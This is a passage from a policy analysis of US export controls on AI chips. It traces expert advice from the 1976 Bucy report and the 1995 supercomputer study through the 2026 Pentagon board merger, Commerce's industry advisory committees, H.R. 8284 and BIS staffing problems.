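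The panels ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. All four gave the highest rating to complete factories, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures, and the lowest to trade exhibitions, sales brochures and products sold without detailed technical data. The members believed that foreign engineers could rarely learn current manufacturing methods by taking a finished product apart. They based the ranking on their own experience and called it arbitrary, but the close agreement between people from such different industries gives it some weight.

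The task force proposed putting most effort into three kinds of export:

- large bodies of design and manufacturing information, with detailed instructions
- "keystone" equipment, meaning the special machine without which a production line of otherwise ordinary machines cannot work
- products that come with advanced know-how about operating, applying or maintaining them

The machines that print the finest circuits onto chips are a modern example of keystone equipment. The United States and its allies restrict their sale to China, which is one reason Huawei cannot simply make more AI chips.

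Bucy's group also wanted controls to depend on how fast a technology was advancing and how far ahead America was. If the buyer was a few years behind on the same path, officials should compare what it would gain now with what it would soon achieve anyway. If America had made a sudden leap that the buyer could not match by steady improvement, officials should refuse to export the key parts of that advance. The report recommended that people from industry and government who were currently working with the technology make this judgement, with help from the intelligence agencies.

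The task force also wanted officials to judge each product by its "intrinsic utility", meaning what it enables the user to do, more than by the buyer's promises about how it would be used. It expected most commercial products to pass this test and thought officials should approve them quickly. An AI chip might well fail, because much of its military value lies in the calculations it can perform, even though the buyer learns little from it about how to make another. Citing the Bucy report in favour of free trade in AI chips would therefore mean ignoring this part of it.

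Bucy's task force saw the difficulty of relying on sellers to police their customers. American companies that sold large computers to communist countries sometimes had to keep staff on site and submit detailed monthly accounts of how the machine was used. They were also supposed to report violations. The task force thought this conflict of interest made strict enforcement unlikely, and noted that a company's staff abroad would have no diplomatic protection if they accused a customer. Nvidia's plan to track its chips at overseas cloud providers raises a similar problem, although letting the Commerce Department audit the records reduces the reliance on Nvidia's word.

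Bucy's recommendations suited Texas Instruments in some respects. A chip maker profits from selling more products abroad and benefits if the government stops its competitors from selling manufacturing secrets. The report criticized companies that sold such secrets for cash or for access to state-controlled markets. But controls on know-how would also prevent Texas Instruments from making such deals. The aircraft and instrument makers on the other panels reached the same conclusion as Bucy, and officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and Commerce took part too, so it would be hard to dismiss the findings as industry lobbying.

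Under their terms, the members were to identify every technology that needed the greatest possible protection, but they chose to study only four industries and hoped that the Pentagon would apply their method to the rest. They also left the practical details of export licensing to others because they considered these outside their charter.

### From the report to the Militarily Critical Technologies List

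Defense Secretary Harold Brown adopted the know-how approach as interim policy in 1977, and Congress followed with the Export Administration Act of 1979. The act required the Pentagon to list technologies whose export could significantly advance another country's military systems. Bucy's report had an unusually clear effect on the statute. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) shows that the act told the Pentagon to consider Bucy's three kinds of export, in almost the same words, and added a fourth: equipment that would reveal how an American military system was designed or made.

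The Pentagon published the first Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980. It was supposed to give officials technical limits for each technology, which the Commerce Department would build into its own list of controlled goods. The Pentagon's list did not ban anything by itself. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the government, organised volunteers from government, industry and universities into working groups to write and update the list.

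Bucy had wanted officials to spend less time on harmless goods, but limiting the controls proved difficult. In 1987 a National Academies panel looked for a better balance between military security, economic vitality and scientific progress. Its members from industry included Herbert Dwight of the laser maker Spectra-Physics, who had also served on Bucy's instruments panel. In *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, a consultant to the study said the members generally thought that much of what the Pentagon was trying to control was impractical to control. He also accused the Pentagon of stalling the process for freeing technologies that the Soviet Union could get elsewhere, a process that had no deadline.

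The technologies list grew to more than 500 data sheets in 20 sections. The volunteers had to decide the level at which each technology became militarily critical, and their chairs did not all use the same definition. Some experts were too busy to take part fully. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that nine of the 20 sections, including electronics, had not changed since 1996. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it would have grown about 32-fold in that time.

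Pentagon offices were supposed to check each update, but eight of the reviewing offices admitted that they lacked the expertise, and five did not review the drafts at all. The programme's managers assumed that an office agreed if it did not reply within 30 days, and they told GAO that the small number of comments showed the process worked well. In 1996, the Air Force had ordered its staff not to use the list, because it doubted the list's accuracy.

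The Pentagon then tried to fix the list. It doubled the annual budget to $4 million in 2007, updated every section at least once and set a new goal of revising each one every two years. In 2011 it cut the budget to about $1.5 million and the updates stopped. By 2013 the officials who reviewed export licences were ignoring the list and instead calling experts they knew, whom they considered more up to date. Other Pentagon offices still needed the list to decide which parts of a weapon to protect from tampering, and at least one of them began writing its own.

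Officials who phone an expert may well get a better answer than they would from an old data sheet. But other agencies don't hear the reasoning in a private conversation, and the official has to know whom to call. Poor upkeep was much of the reason the list failed, since $4 million a year was tiny compared with the value of the trade it was meant to inform. The design was also weak, because volunteers gained little from keeping hundreds of technical limits current.

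Congress tried again in the 2019 defence act, which required the Pentagon to keep a new list of critical programmes, technologies and research areas, according to GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies*. Officials from Commerce, State and the Treasury told GAO they could use the list if the Pentagon communicated it effectively.

### The supercomputer study of 1995

By the mid-1990s, limits that officials had written for rare supercomputers were beginning to apply to business computers. The government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of today's total processing performance (TPP), and since 1994 it had generally treated machines above 1,500 MTOPS as supercomputers. The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned three academics, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, to work out where the limit should be. They published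 their answer, *Building on the Basics*, through Stanford University in November 1995.

They reasoned that controls were worth having only if three conditions held: some important military work required very fast computers, countries that worried the United States could do that work, and governments could control machines of the necessary speed. If any of these was false, a limit would cost American companies sales without making anyone safer.

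To test the last condition, Goodman and his colleagues looked for the most powerful computer that governments could not realistically control. Officials can track a room-sized machine that its maker installs and services, but they have little hope of tracking a cabinet-sized server once its maker has sold thousands through dealers. Expandable machines were especially hard to control because a foreign buyer could order one with a few processors, well under the limit, and add more later.

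They then examined computing in American military programmes, from weapons design to weather forecasting, to find the least powerful computer that could usefully do each job. Suppose that governments cannot control anything below 4,500 MTOPS. A limit could not stop a buyer from doing a job that needs 3,000, because the buyer can already get a suitable machine. If another important job needs 10,000, a limit anywhere between 4,500 and 10,000 could deny the buyer that capability. Where to set the limit within that range is a policy choice, because a higher limit blocks fewer civilian sales but leaves a smaller margin for error.

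In 1995 the study estimated that the most powerful uncontrollable machines ran at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. It expected them to reach about 7,000 by 1997, so a limit well under 7,000 would soon become unenforceable. Many of the important military uses clustered around 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. The expected growth would take uncontrollable machines past 10,000 MTOPS by about 1999, so any limit would need frequent revision.

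The minimum computing power for a military job is hard to define, because a slower machine can often do the same calculation in more time. A calculation that takes ten hours on a 10,000-MTOPS machine might take about 20 hours on a 5,000-MTOPS machine with enough memory, and a weapons designer can usually wait another day. American scientists had designed most of the country's nuclear weapons on computers much slower than those in dispute. Setting a minimum works best for jobs with a deadline, such as weather forecasting, or for problems too large to fit on a smaller machine.

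President Clinton announced new limits in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996.

| Destination | Licence required |
|---|---|
| Western Europe, Japan and other close allies | For no speed |
| South Korea, much of Latin America and others | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| China, Russia, India and others | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, above 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones |
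| Iran, North Korea and a few others | Nearly all sales, with a near-total ban |

GAO reviewed the decision in September 1998 and found the evidence thin. The study had been a key reason for the change, but it contained no empirical analysis for its claim that machines below a certain speed were uncontrollable. It also had not assessed whether countries such as China could use fast computers for military work, although its terms required this. Goodman and his colleagues had asserted one of their three conditions and left another untested. The study's principal author told GAO that the government's data were too poor to make the assessment, and the study had recommended collecting better data. The government had raised the limits without doing its own analysis of the threat.

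GAO also looked for foreign suppliers and found that American companies still dominated the world market. This was a weaker objection, because the study mainly argued that American machines were already so numerous and so widely resold that the government could not keep track of them. GAO was right to want figures on that, such as how many servers dealers had resold or how often inspectors lost track of one.

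The limits also relied on American sellers to tell civilian buyers in China or Russia from military ones. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold computers to one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring companies to notify the government before selling anything faster than 2,000 MTOPS to countries in that group, so that officials could object. The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* later treated fast computers as one of its three main subjects, alongside satellites and machine tools.

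Later events supported the study's prediction that fast computers would spread, though they do not show that 7,000 was the right figure for 1996. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as so powerful that the government restricted its export. By 2002 the government had raised the main limit to 190,000 MTOPS. Goodman's comparison can still be used for AI chips, but they are harder to place on a single scale. A buyer can link many weaker chips together or rent strong ones abroad, so officials would have to estimate the total computing power the buyer could assemble, rather than the speed of the best machine it could buy.

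### The merger of 2026

On 29 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the DSB to merge with the Defense Innovation Board (Department of War, *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, 2026). The Innovation Board was created in 2016 and had included business leaders such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Department of War (2026) gave formal notice of the new board on 19 February and filed its charter six days later. The charter allows up to 40 members and expires after two years unless the department renews it. The board's estimated cost is about $7.1 million a year.

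The Defense Science Board has two permanent panels, each with up to 15 members. The Subcommittee on Strategic Options looks for military concepts and technologies that would make it cheaper for the United States to deter or fight an opponent. The Subcommittee on National Security Innovation studies new technologies and what the Pentagon can learn from business. Like temporary task forces, both panels must be given a task before they start work, and they report only to the full board.

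The first 18 members included the chair, Milan Nikolich, a physicist at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and a former Pentagon research director (Edwards, 2026, *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board*). The Department of War later announced a second round of members, which brought the total to 33. The board includes Victoria Coleman, who co-chaired the 2022 chip study before leaving for a government post, so at least one member knows the subject well.

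The department argues that two boards gave competing recommendations and that a single board will give fast, coherent advice. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who created the board, promised "clear answers, not more bureaucracy" in MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Form New Innovation Board*. Faster advice would help with chips, because the 2022 study took more than two and a half years. But most of that time passed after the last listed briefing, and merging two boards does not by itself shorten the writing, the security review or the wait for a sponsor's attention.

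Relying on a single board also has a drawback. When two advisers with different backgrounds disagree, the official learns that the question is harder than either suggested, but a merged board can settle such disagreements before the official hears of them. The loss may be modest here, because the two boards mostly did different work. According to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, the Innovation Board proposed broad changes, such as a move to cloud computing and a set of ethical principles for military AI. The DSB mostly wrote reports on specific problems.

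A former senior defence official quoted in the article said that the new board's almost entirely male and all-white membership would damage its credibility with the public, but wanted it to examine every aspect of AI. The article also cited planned cuts of nearly 5 per cent in the Pentagon's support for university research, and raised the question of whether the new board would meet in public, as the Innovation Board had, or in private like the DSB.

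The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's early meetings were private. The Department of Defense closed a three-day session in May because secret and public material would be too closely mixed to separate (*Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2026), and it gave the same reason for closing another in July. Meetings for a study of chip exports would probably be closed too, since the study would need intelligence reports and company secrets. The public would then have to rely on whatever summary the Pentagon chose to release.

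All of those sessions dealt with whether to change the legal status of a missile test site on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll. So did a closed meeting in June, described in PRIA's *Defense Board's Stealth Session on Missile Upgrades* (2026). The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Current Efforts*, a list with entries from 30 January 2026, also includes the general assignments of the two permanent panels and a study of how the Pentagon should organise its software work. None of this published work concerns AI chips or their export, although a secret task might not appear.

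AI chip exports would fit the innovation panel, whose remit covers emerging technologies. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board counts generative AI among the topics that its members and predecessors have recently studied. Congress ordered the Kwajalein study and the software study through the annual defence acts, and could order one on AI chip exports the same way.

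## Standing industry committees at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department cannot give the Pentagon's science board a task, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has standing technical advisory committees (TACs) of industry and government members. Unlike a task force, a TAC can take up a new question without a sponsor and can have employees of the companies BIS regulates as full members. For example, an Nvidia engineer could help write a TAC's recommendations on chip exports, but could at most brief a Pentagon task force.

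### How a committee works

Companies can ask for a committee themselves. The federal rules, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730—Technical Advisory Committees* reprints, allow any producer of controlled goods to request one for its kind of product. BIS has to set it up if the product is hard to assess for technical reasons and a "substantial segment" of American producers want it. Any of these groups is normally large enough:

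- at least 30 per cent of the producers
- three or more producers that together make at least 30 per cent of output by value
- at least 20 per cent of the producers, if they also make at least 20 per cent of output by value

If ten American companies designed AI chips, Nvidia and any one other company could meet the last test, because Nvidia alone sells far more than a fifth of the total. Congress can also order a committee, as it did for emerging technology in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

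Commerce asks producers and others for nominations and chooses the industry members from the nominees. It is supposed to balance large and small firms, regions and product lines as far as it can. It also picks government members from the agencies with an interest in the subject. The Bureau of Industry and Security says all members must be American citizens, which probably excludes some of the engineers who know the chips best. Industry members can serve no more than four years in a row, and anyone who misses four consecutive meetings loses their seat.

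The members elect a chair, who calls the meetings, but BIS controls what they discuss. A BIS employee must approve each agenda, attend each meeting, and end it if he or she thinks the public interest requires it. Senior officials can tell that employee to chair a meeting, and they may suggest candidates for the chair. A committee would therefore need BIS's permission to put on its agenda the question of whether BIS was right to approve the H200 licences.

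Meetings usually have an open part and a closed part. Outsiders can speak in the open part if there is time, and they can send written statements before or after any meeting. In the closed part, members discuss draft rules, trade secrets and classified material. BIS must announce each meeting at least 20 days ahead. The minutes must record who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded.

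The committee advises the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration and, through him, the Under Secretary who heads BIS. A subcommittee on chips would have to persuade the full committee first, because it may not advise the department directly. The rules do not require officials to accept the advice, reply to it or explain why they rejected it.

### The two committees that cover chips

The Information Systems committee covers electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, it is to advise on technical specifications, on the quantity and quality of comparable foreign products, and on changes to the regulations and the list of controlled goods. It is the natural committee to ask what an AI chip can do and whether Huawei could supply a substitute. But the public can't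 tell who its members are, because the bureau's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* page shows "Coming soon" instead of a member list.

The Emerging Technology committee is supposed to look further ahead, at technologies that companies may develop over the next five or ten years, including advanced computing and AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security renewed it in August 2026. The bureau's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* has stricter secrecy terms than the sister committee's charter, and the committee's budget is smaller.

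| | Information Systems | Emerging Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Charter filed | June 2025 | August 2026 |
| Maximum number of members | 60 | 50 |
| Security clearance | Members must be able to qualify for Secret, or whatever level their work needs | Top Secret with access to intelligence material, or the Energy Department's Q clearance |
| Meetings | Quarterly, unless the chair decides otherwise | At least every 120 days |
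| Records | Open to the public, subject to the usual exemptions | Exempt from the public-access rules |
| BIS staff time a year | 0.3 of a person | 0.3 of a person |
| Annual cost to BIS | $53,182 | $27,498 |

Staff time for the Emerging Technology committee comes to about 16 weeks of one employee's year. If the committee had all 50 members, BIS would spend about $550 a year on each. The Pentagon's new science board costs roughly 260 times as much as the whole committee, though the comparison is slightly unfair because a committee that only holds meetings needs less money than a board that produces long studies. But 16 weeks is little time to organise meetings, keep records and support 50 people, let alone test a company's claims about its chips, so the members or their employers have to do almost all the research.

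BIS does not pay the members or reimburse their travel, although the general rules allow it to cover travel. Nvidia can easily afford to send an engineer from California to Washington several times a year, while a university may not think the trips worthwhile. The small budget therefore favours companies with money at stake, even though the committee is supposed to be balanced.

The high clearances could make the Emerging Technology committee much more useful. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance could read an intelligence report on a Chinese laboratory and judge whether its work needs the newest chips. Members waiting for a clearance can attend only the parts of meetings that their current clearance allows. These background checks often take many months, which would use up part of a member's four years.

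A security clearance also does not entitle its holder to see every secret. Officials would be unlikely to show their files on Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under investigation for possible smuggling, to a committee that includes an Nvidia employee. The committee is therefore better placed to examine military uses of chips than the conduct of its members' customers.

Members of the Emerging Technology committee must also sign a non-disclosure agreement covering nonpublic information, classified or not. If they mention their membership when speaking in public, they must say that their views are their own. Congress exempted the committee from requirements to meet in public, let outsiders take part, open its records and transcripts, and deposit its reports with the Library of Congress. The chair must still write an annual report with a summary of the committee's recommendations.

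### Members who represent an interest

The outside members of both committees serve as representatives, not as special government employees, which is the temporary status Pentagon advisers receive. A representative speaks for a company, an industry or another group with a stake in the outcome, and is expected to give advice that favours that group.

Because of this difference, the conflict-of-interest rules largely do not apply to representatives. The criminal law that restricts who can join a Pentagon task force does not cover them, because they are not government employees. They do not have to sell their shares, leave the room when the committee discusses their employer's products, or file the financial disclosures that temporary employees file.

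Suppose BIS asked the Information Systems committee whether to raise the ceiling for case-by-case review from 21,000 to 40,000 on the legal measure of computing power. Nvidia's B200, which scores about 36,000, would then fall under the limit. An Nvidia representative could argue for the change while owning Nvidia shares, but a special government employee with the same job and shares would need a waiver to take part, which the government would have good reason to refuse.

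BIS has a sensible reason for this arrangement, since a committee that excluded everyone with a stake in AI chips would exclude most of the people who understand them. Officials also know whom a company's representative speaks for, so they can allow for the bias. This is harder with a professor. BIS may appoint him for his expertise, but the charters treat him as a representative too, and it isn't obvious whom he represents. If he is a paid consultant to a chip maker, the other members may never find out, because neither charter requires outside members to disclose their financial interests.

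A representative also has no duty to volunteer facts that would hurt his employer. A chip maker's engineer who saw a draft of BIS's 2022 rule might have spotted the gap that later let Nvidia sell the A800, but pointing it out would have deprived his employer of a profitable product. It is not publicly known whether anyone on a committee noticed the gap.

Members may learn as much from BIS as they teach it. A non-disclosure agreement can stop an engineer from telling colleagues about a draft limit, but he will still know the number when he goes back to designing chips. Companies without a seat do not get this early warning. BIS could reduce the risk by appointing lawyers and compliance managers instead of designers, though they would know less about the chips.

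### The open sessions

The committees' public sessions used to last hours. In 2025 BIS told some members that it would limit most sessions to 15 minutes and hold them only online, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns*. Its officials would also need approval from senior leaders before giving updates. At five meetings in a row, however, the public part lasted less than a minute, and BIS muted every caller. The Regulations and Procedures committee, which dealt with how the export rules work in practice, held a public session of 36 seconds on 9 September.

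Industry observers and officials traced the change to that committee's previous meeting, in June. A BIS employee had told the audience that the bureau was working on a rule about subsidiaries of companies on its Entity List. The list names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and the rule could extend the restrictions to firms that a listed company mostly owned. BIS issued such a rule on 29 September, so listed companies that heard about the remark in June had more than three months to place orders or rearrange their ownership.

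BIS did not answer Export Compliance Daily's questions, but its meeting notices include legal grounds for secrecy. In a June 2026 Federal Register notice, it cited the need to protect trade secrets and to avoid disclosures that would frustrate a planned government action. Both are good reasons to close part of a meeting. Nvidia would not describe an unreleased chip in front of AMD's lawyers and the press, and a buyer who learned of a coming limit could stockpile chips before it took effect.

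Critics of the change mostly objected to losing the open sessions. Matthew Borman, who worked at BIS for more than three decades, told Export Compliance Daily that the sessions let the bureau hear from companies without a seat on the committees. He knew of no other regular channel for this apart from written comments on rules. Another former official recalled two freight forwarders, who arrange shipments for exporters, dialling in with useful recommendations and raising questions that the sworn-in members might not have asked. This could matter a great deal for AI chips, because smuggling usually happens after the first sale, and the people who handle the cargo may notice what the manufacturer misses.

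Several former officials also questioned whether muting the public was legal. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally lets outsiders attend meetings and speak or submit statements. BIS's notices had told people they could present oral statements, but callers got only 36 seconds on a muted line.

The argument for secrecy is strong when officials discuss draft rules, but it does not explain why BIS silenced the callers. A freight forwarder who describes a suspicious shipment reveals nothing about the government's plans. BIS could have told its own staff not to discuss future rules while letting everyone else talk.

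The June 2026 meeting of the Emerging Technology committee was slightly more open. People could attend in person again, and BIS scheduled 15 minutes in public, with oral statements if time allowed, followed by up to six and a half hours in private. The notice ruled out virtual attendance but also included instructions for registering for it. BIS cited the ordinary exceptions for trade secrets and planned actions as grounds for closing the rest of the meeting, although Congress had already exempted this committee from the duty to meet in public.

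For the closed session, BIS asked participants to name technologies that it does not yet control but should. Companies are well placed to answer, but they have a reason to name a competitor's products before their own. BIS did not ask in its notice for technologies that it should stop controlling.

The loss of open sessions was part of a wider decline in BIS's contact with the public and industry. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* found that BIS had engaged less with the public and processed licences more slowly than usual. The law firm attributed this partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. In November 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) still described a department that was concentrating on enforcement and talking less to industry. BIS now lists only the Information Systems and Emerging Technology committees, and no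 longer the Regulations and Procedures committee.

### Whether the advice has changed a rule

The public record contains little evidence that the committees change rules. The best evidence is from October 2023, when BIS simplified the formula for a chip's computing power, the most important measure in the chip rules, after discussing the formula's ambiguities with its industry committee.

The example is weaker than it looks, because companies had also complained about the formula in public comments and BIS might have corrected it anyway. It was also an easy question on which to trust industry, because officials and chip makers both wanted a definition that everyone would read the same way. In theory, an interested adviser is most believable when its interests match those of the officials it advises. A stronger example would be a committee persuading BIS to move a performance limit, but no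 public case of that has come to light.

Two people who know the committees disagree about their influence. Borman believed the public sessions helped inform BIS's decisions. Felice Laird, a consultant who had given feedback at the meetings, told Export Compliance Daily that senior leaders rarely came and that it was unclear whether BIS acted on what it heard. Both have some interest in the answer, since Borman now works as a trade lawyer for industry and Laird advises companies on compliance.

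At the June 2025 meeting, Laird urged BIS to replace or formally revoke the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration rule requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration had announced in May that it would drop the rule, leaving companies with a rule that was on the books but not enforced. Laird never received a reply. BIS formally revoked the rule 17 months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Because BIS had announced its plan before she spoke, the revocation is not evidence that anyone listened to her.

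Evidence of the committees' influence is scarce partly because of secrecy. An engineer might persuade BIS in a closed session to drop a badly drafted definition, and the public would never see the draft. Members must keep deliberations confidential, so they cannot easily take credit. The lack of published examples is therefore only weak evidence that the committees have no influence.

The committees' position in the government is a stronger reason for doubt. They advise BIS, but officials above BIS made the most important chip decisions of the past year, on H200 sales and remote access. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), and it took effect as soon as BIS published it, with 60 days for public comments afterwards. Even excellent advice to the head of BIS may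 have no effect on a rule written elsewhere in the government.

### H.R. 8284

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has tried to change who sits on the committees. His case against BIS goes back to his December 2023 review, which concluded that the bureau too often put business ahead of national security, according to Mondaq's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Releases Report On 90-Day Review Of BIS*. The review also cited officials who claimed that BIS routinely ignored other agencies' views on whether a product was controlled.

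In April 2026 McCaul told colleagues that the committees had long been "made up solely of industry voices" (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). Under the rules, however, committees are supposed to include government members, and the Emerging Technology charter lists academic research and national security policy among the desired areas of expertise. There is no published list of the Information Systems committee's members, so outsiders can't check how well McCaul's description fits it.

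The U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), introduced on 15 April as H.R. 8284, would require eight committees, including one for computing that covers chips, AI and quantum computers. National security experts, industry specialists and academics would each hold a third of the seats. Members would serve for three years and sign non-disclosure agreements.

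Each committee would have to meet at least every 120 days, and Congress would receive the minutes within 30 days. At least once a year, each committee would assess developments in its field and send recommendations to Congress and the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. BIS would have to publish the members' names and the meeting schedule.

The 120-day meeting minimum would change little, because the Emerging Technology committee already has one and the Information Systems committee normally meets more often. The annual assessments would matter more. The head of BIS can now quietly shelve a committee's advice, but under the bill three other departments and Congress would see it too. A committee could have used an annual assessment to warn Congress in 2024 about the fast memory of Nvidia's H20, but BIS would not have had to act, and the bill does not require anyone to answer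 the recommendations.

Dividing the seats into equal thirds would make it harder for companies to dominate a committee. On a 60-member computing committee, 20 members would come from industry and 40 from elsewhere. But the industry members would still know far more than the others about customers and unreleased chips. Advisers with opposed interests help an official most when they know the same facts, but the bill does not require companies to share their data with the rest of the committee.

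McCaul's bill also leaves the three categories undefined. A chip maker's head of government affairs who used to work at the Pentagon might qualify as a national security expert, and a professor with a chip company's research grant might count as an academic. The bill would not require either to disclose the industry connection. It provides no money for staff, pay or travel, so the academics could struggle to take part as fully as the companies.

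The bill also covers "is-informed" letters, which BIS uses to restrict a single company's product. Licences required by these letters would go through the normal review by several departments. A letter would lapse 60 days after BIS granted a licence under it, unless BIS published its terms. McCaul argued that private letters can restrict one company while a competitor carries on selling.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that the committee adopted an amendment by McCaul on a voice vote and then approved the bill 43 to 1. In June he offered a softer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the eight committees, the 120-day minimum and the annual assessments, but drops the equal thirds and the duty to send minutes to Congress.

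Without the equal thirds, each committee only has to include people from all three groups. A 60-member committee with 58 industry specialists, one security expert and one professor would comply. The June version also removes references to adversaries from the committees' duties. The original duties covered threats from adversaries' access to American technology, but the revised ones cover national security "challenges" related to particular technologies. Without the minutes, Congress would lose its best chance to see how a committee had reached its conclusions, since the annual assessments could leave out disagreements that the minutes would have recorded.

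Two days after McCaul's amendment, Senators Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 4835, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Both sit on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS. Cramer's office called the new advisory committees the bill's most significant reform. Its summary mentions the non-disclosure agreements, three-year terms and reports to Congress, but not equal thirds.

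Neither bill has become law. The House Rules Committee let more than 300 amendments to the defence bill go forward and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. It is unclear whether McCaul's was among those that went forward. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late August, the legislation-tracking website Modern Action still listed the April committee vote as the latest action on H.R. 8284.

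Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three other chip bills to the final defence package. These were the Chip Security Act, on location verification; the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China; and the Match Act, on chip-making equipment. McCaul's bill was not one of the three, but the leaders had yet to release the package's final text, so some of his proposals could still appear in it. H.R. 8284 and S. 4835 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass one of them first.

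## Government experts, compulsory reporting and independent testing

BIS can employ engineers who understand chips, order companies to answer questions about them, or require an outside laboratory to test a product before it is exported, so it does not have to rely on what companies volunteer. In 2026 it added reporting duties and a testing requirement to its chip rules, but by then it had lost many of the people who would have to interpret the results.

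### What government engineers contribute

A BIS licensing officer, often an engineer by training, compares a product's specifications with the list of controlled goods, screens the buyer against watch lists and considers whether to request a check abroad. BIS staff also answer companies' questions about borderline products. GAO found that in 2023 they handled 3,700 requests to classify a product under the rules and 3,411 questions about whether a particular sale needed a licence. A company has to describe its product to get an answer, so officials learn something about what is coming to market.

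The Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration reviews applications for military risk and can ask the armed services what a product would add to a foreign force. The Energy Department looks mainly for nuclear uses. Its Lawrence Livermore laboratory simulates nuclear weapons on El Capitan, a supercomputer built from more than 40,000 AMD processors closely related to the MI325X, which BIS now considers for sale to China. People who run such a machine can estimate how much a faster chip would help a weapons calculation.

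The laboratories can also see designs early. In 2017 the Energy Department awarded $258 million to six companies, including Nvidia and AMD, for research on the next generation of supercomputers. But companies usually share such plans under confidentiality agreements, so a laboratory engineer might know what a future chip will do but be unable to tell the officials drafting a limit for it.

When the agencies disagree about an application, the Operating Committee often settles the matter by attaching conditions to the licence. Defense officials showed GAO seven licences from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions that the committee had agreed to. The officials found out only when they looked up precedents for new applications. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said that the conditions on three of those licences repeated promises the exporter had already made,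 and that those on the other two did not apply to the transaction. BIS may well be right, but it should have checked with the people who wrote the conditions before removing them.

In June 2025 Commerce accepted GAO's four recommendations, which covered staffing, shared information and consultation over conditions. In December it told GAO it did not plan to respond further, and GAO lists all four as open. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether BIS still held regular meetings of the committees that settle disputes. By November 2026 people familiar with BIS described staff cut off from their counterparts in other agencies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*.

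### Staffing and processing times

BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013. Most of the extra posts went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, and most of the rest to enforcement. Export Administration, which writes rules and reviews licences, grew by one position, from 217 to 218. Meanwhile, licence applications rose by 53 per cent, so the annual load increased from about 114 applications per position to 174.

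Those figures predate the 2025 departures from BIS. The bureau's headcount has since fallen by 101, or 19 per cent, according to government personnel data that Transport Topics cited in April 2026. At least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences had left. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025. A person familiar with the bureau said many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

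BIS would find these people hard to replace. Matthew Borman, a former BIS official, acknowledged in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* that industry pays better, and said BIS recruits by offering early responsibility and a sense of mission. Congress increased BIS's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement agents, who usually cannot judge whether a limit on memory speed is set at the right level.

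BIS has not always used its agents well either. It has fewer than 200, and Commerce assigned some of them to guard its secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to The Atlantic, as cited in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Former officials said three or four typically served on his detail at a time. Commerce called the assignments temporary and cited threats against Lutnick. On 20 November, the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

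The time BIS takes to process an application has also grown.

| Period | Applications processed | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar 2024 | No annual report by July 2026 | 60 days |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |

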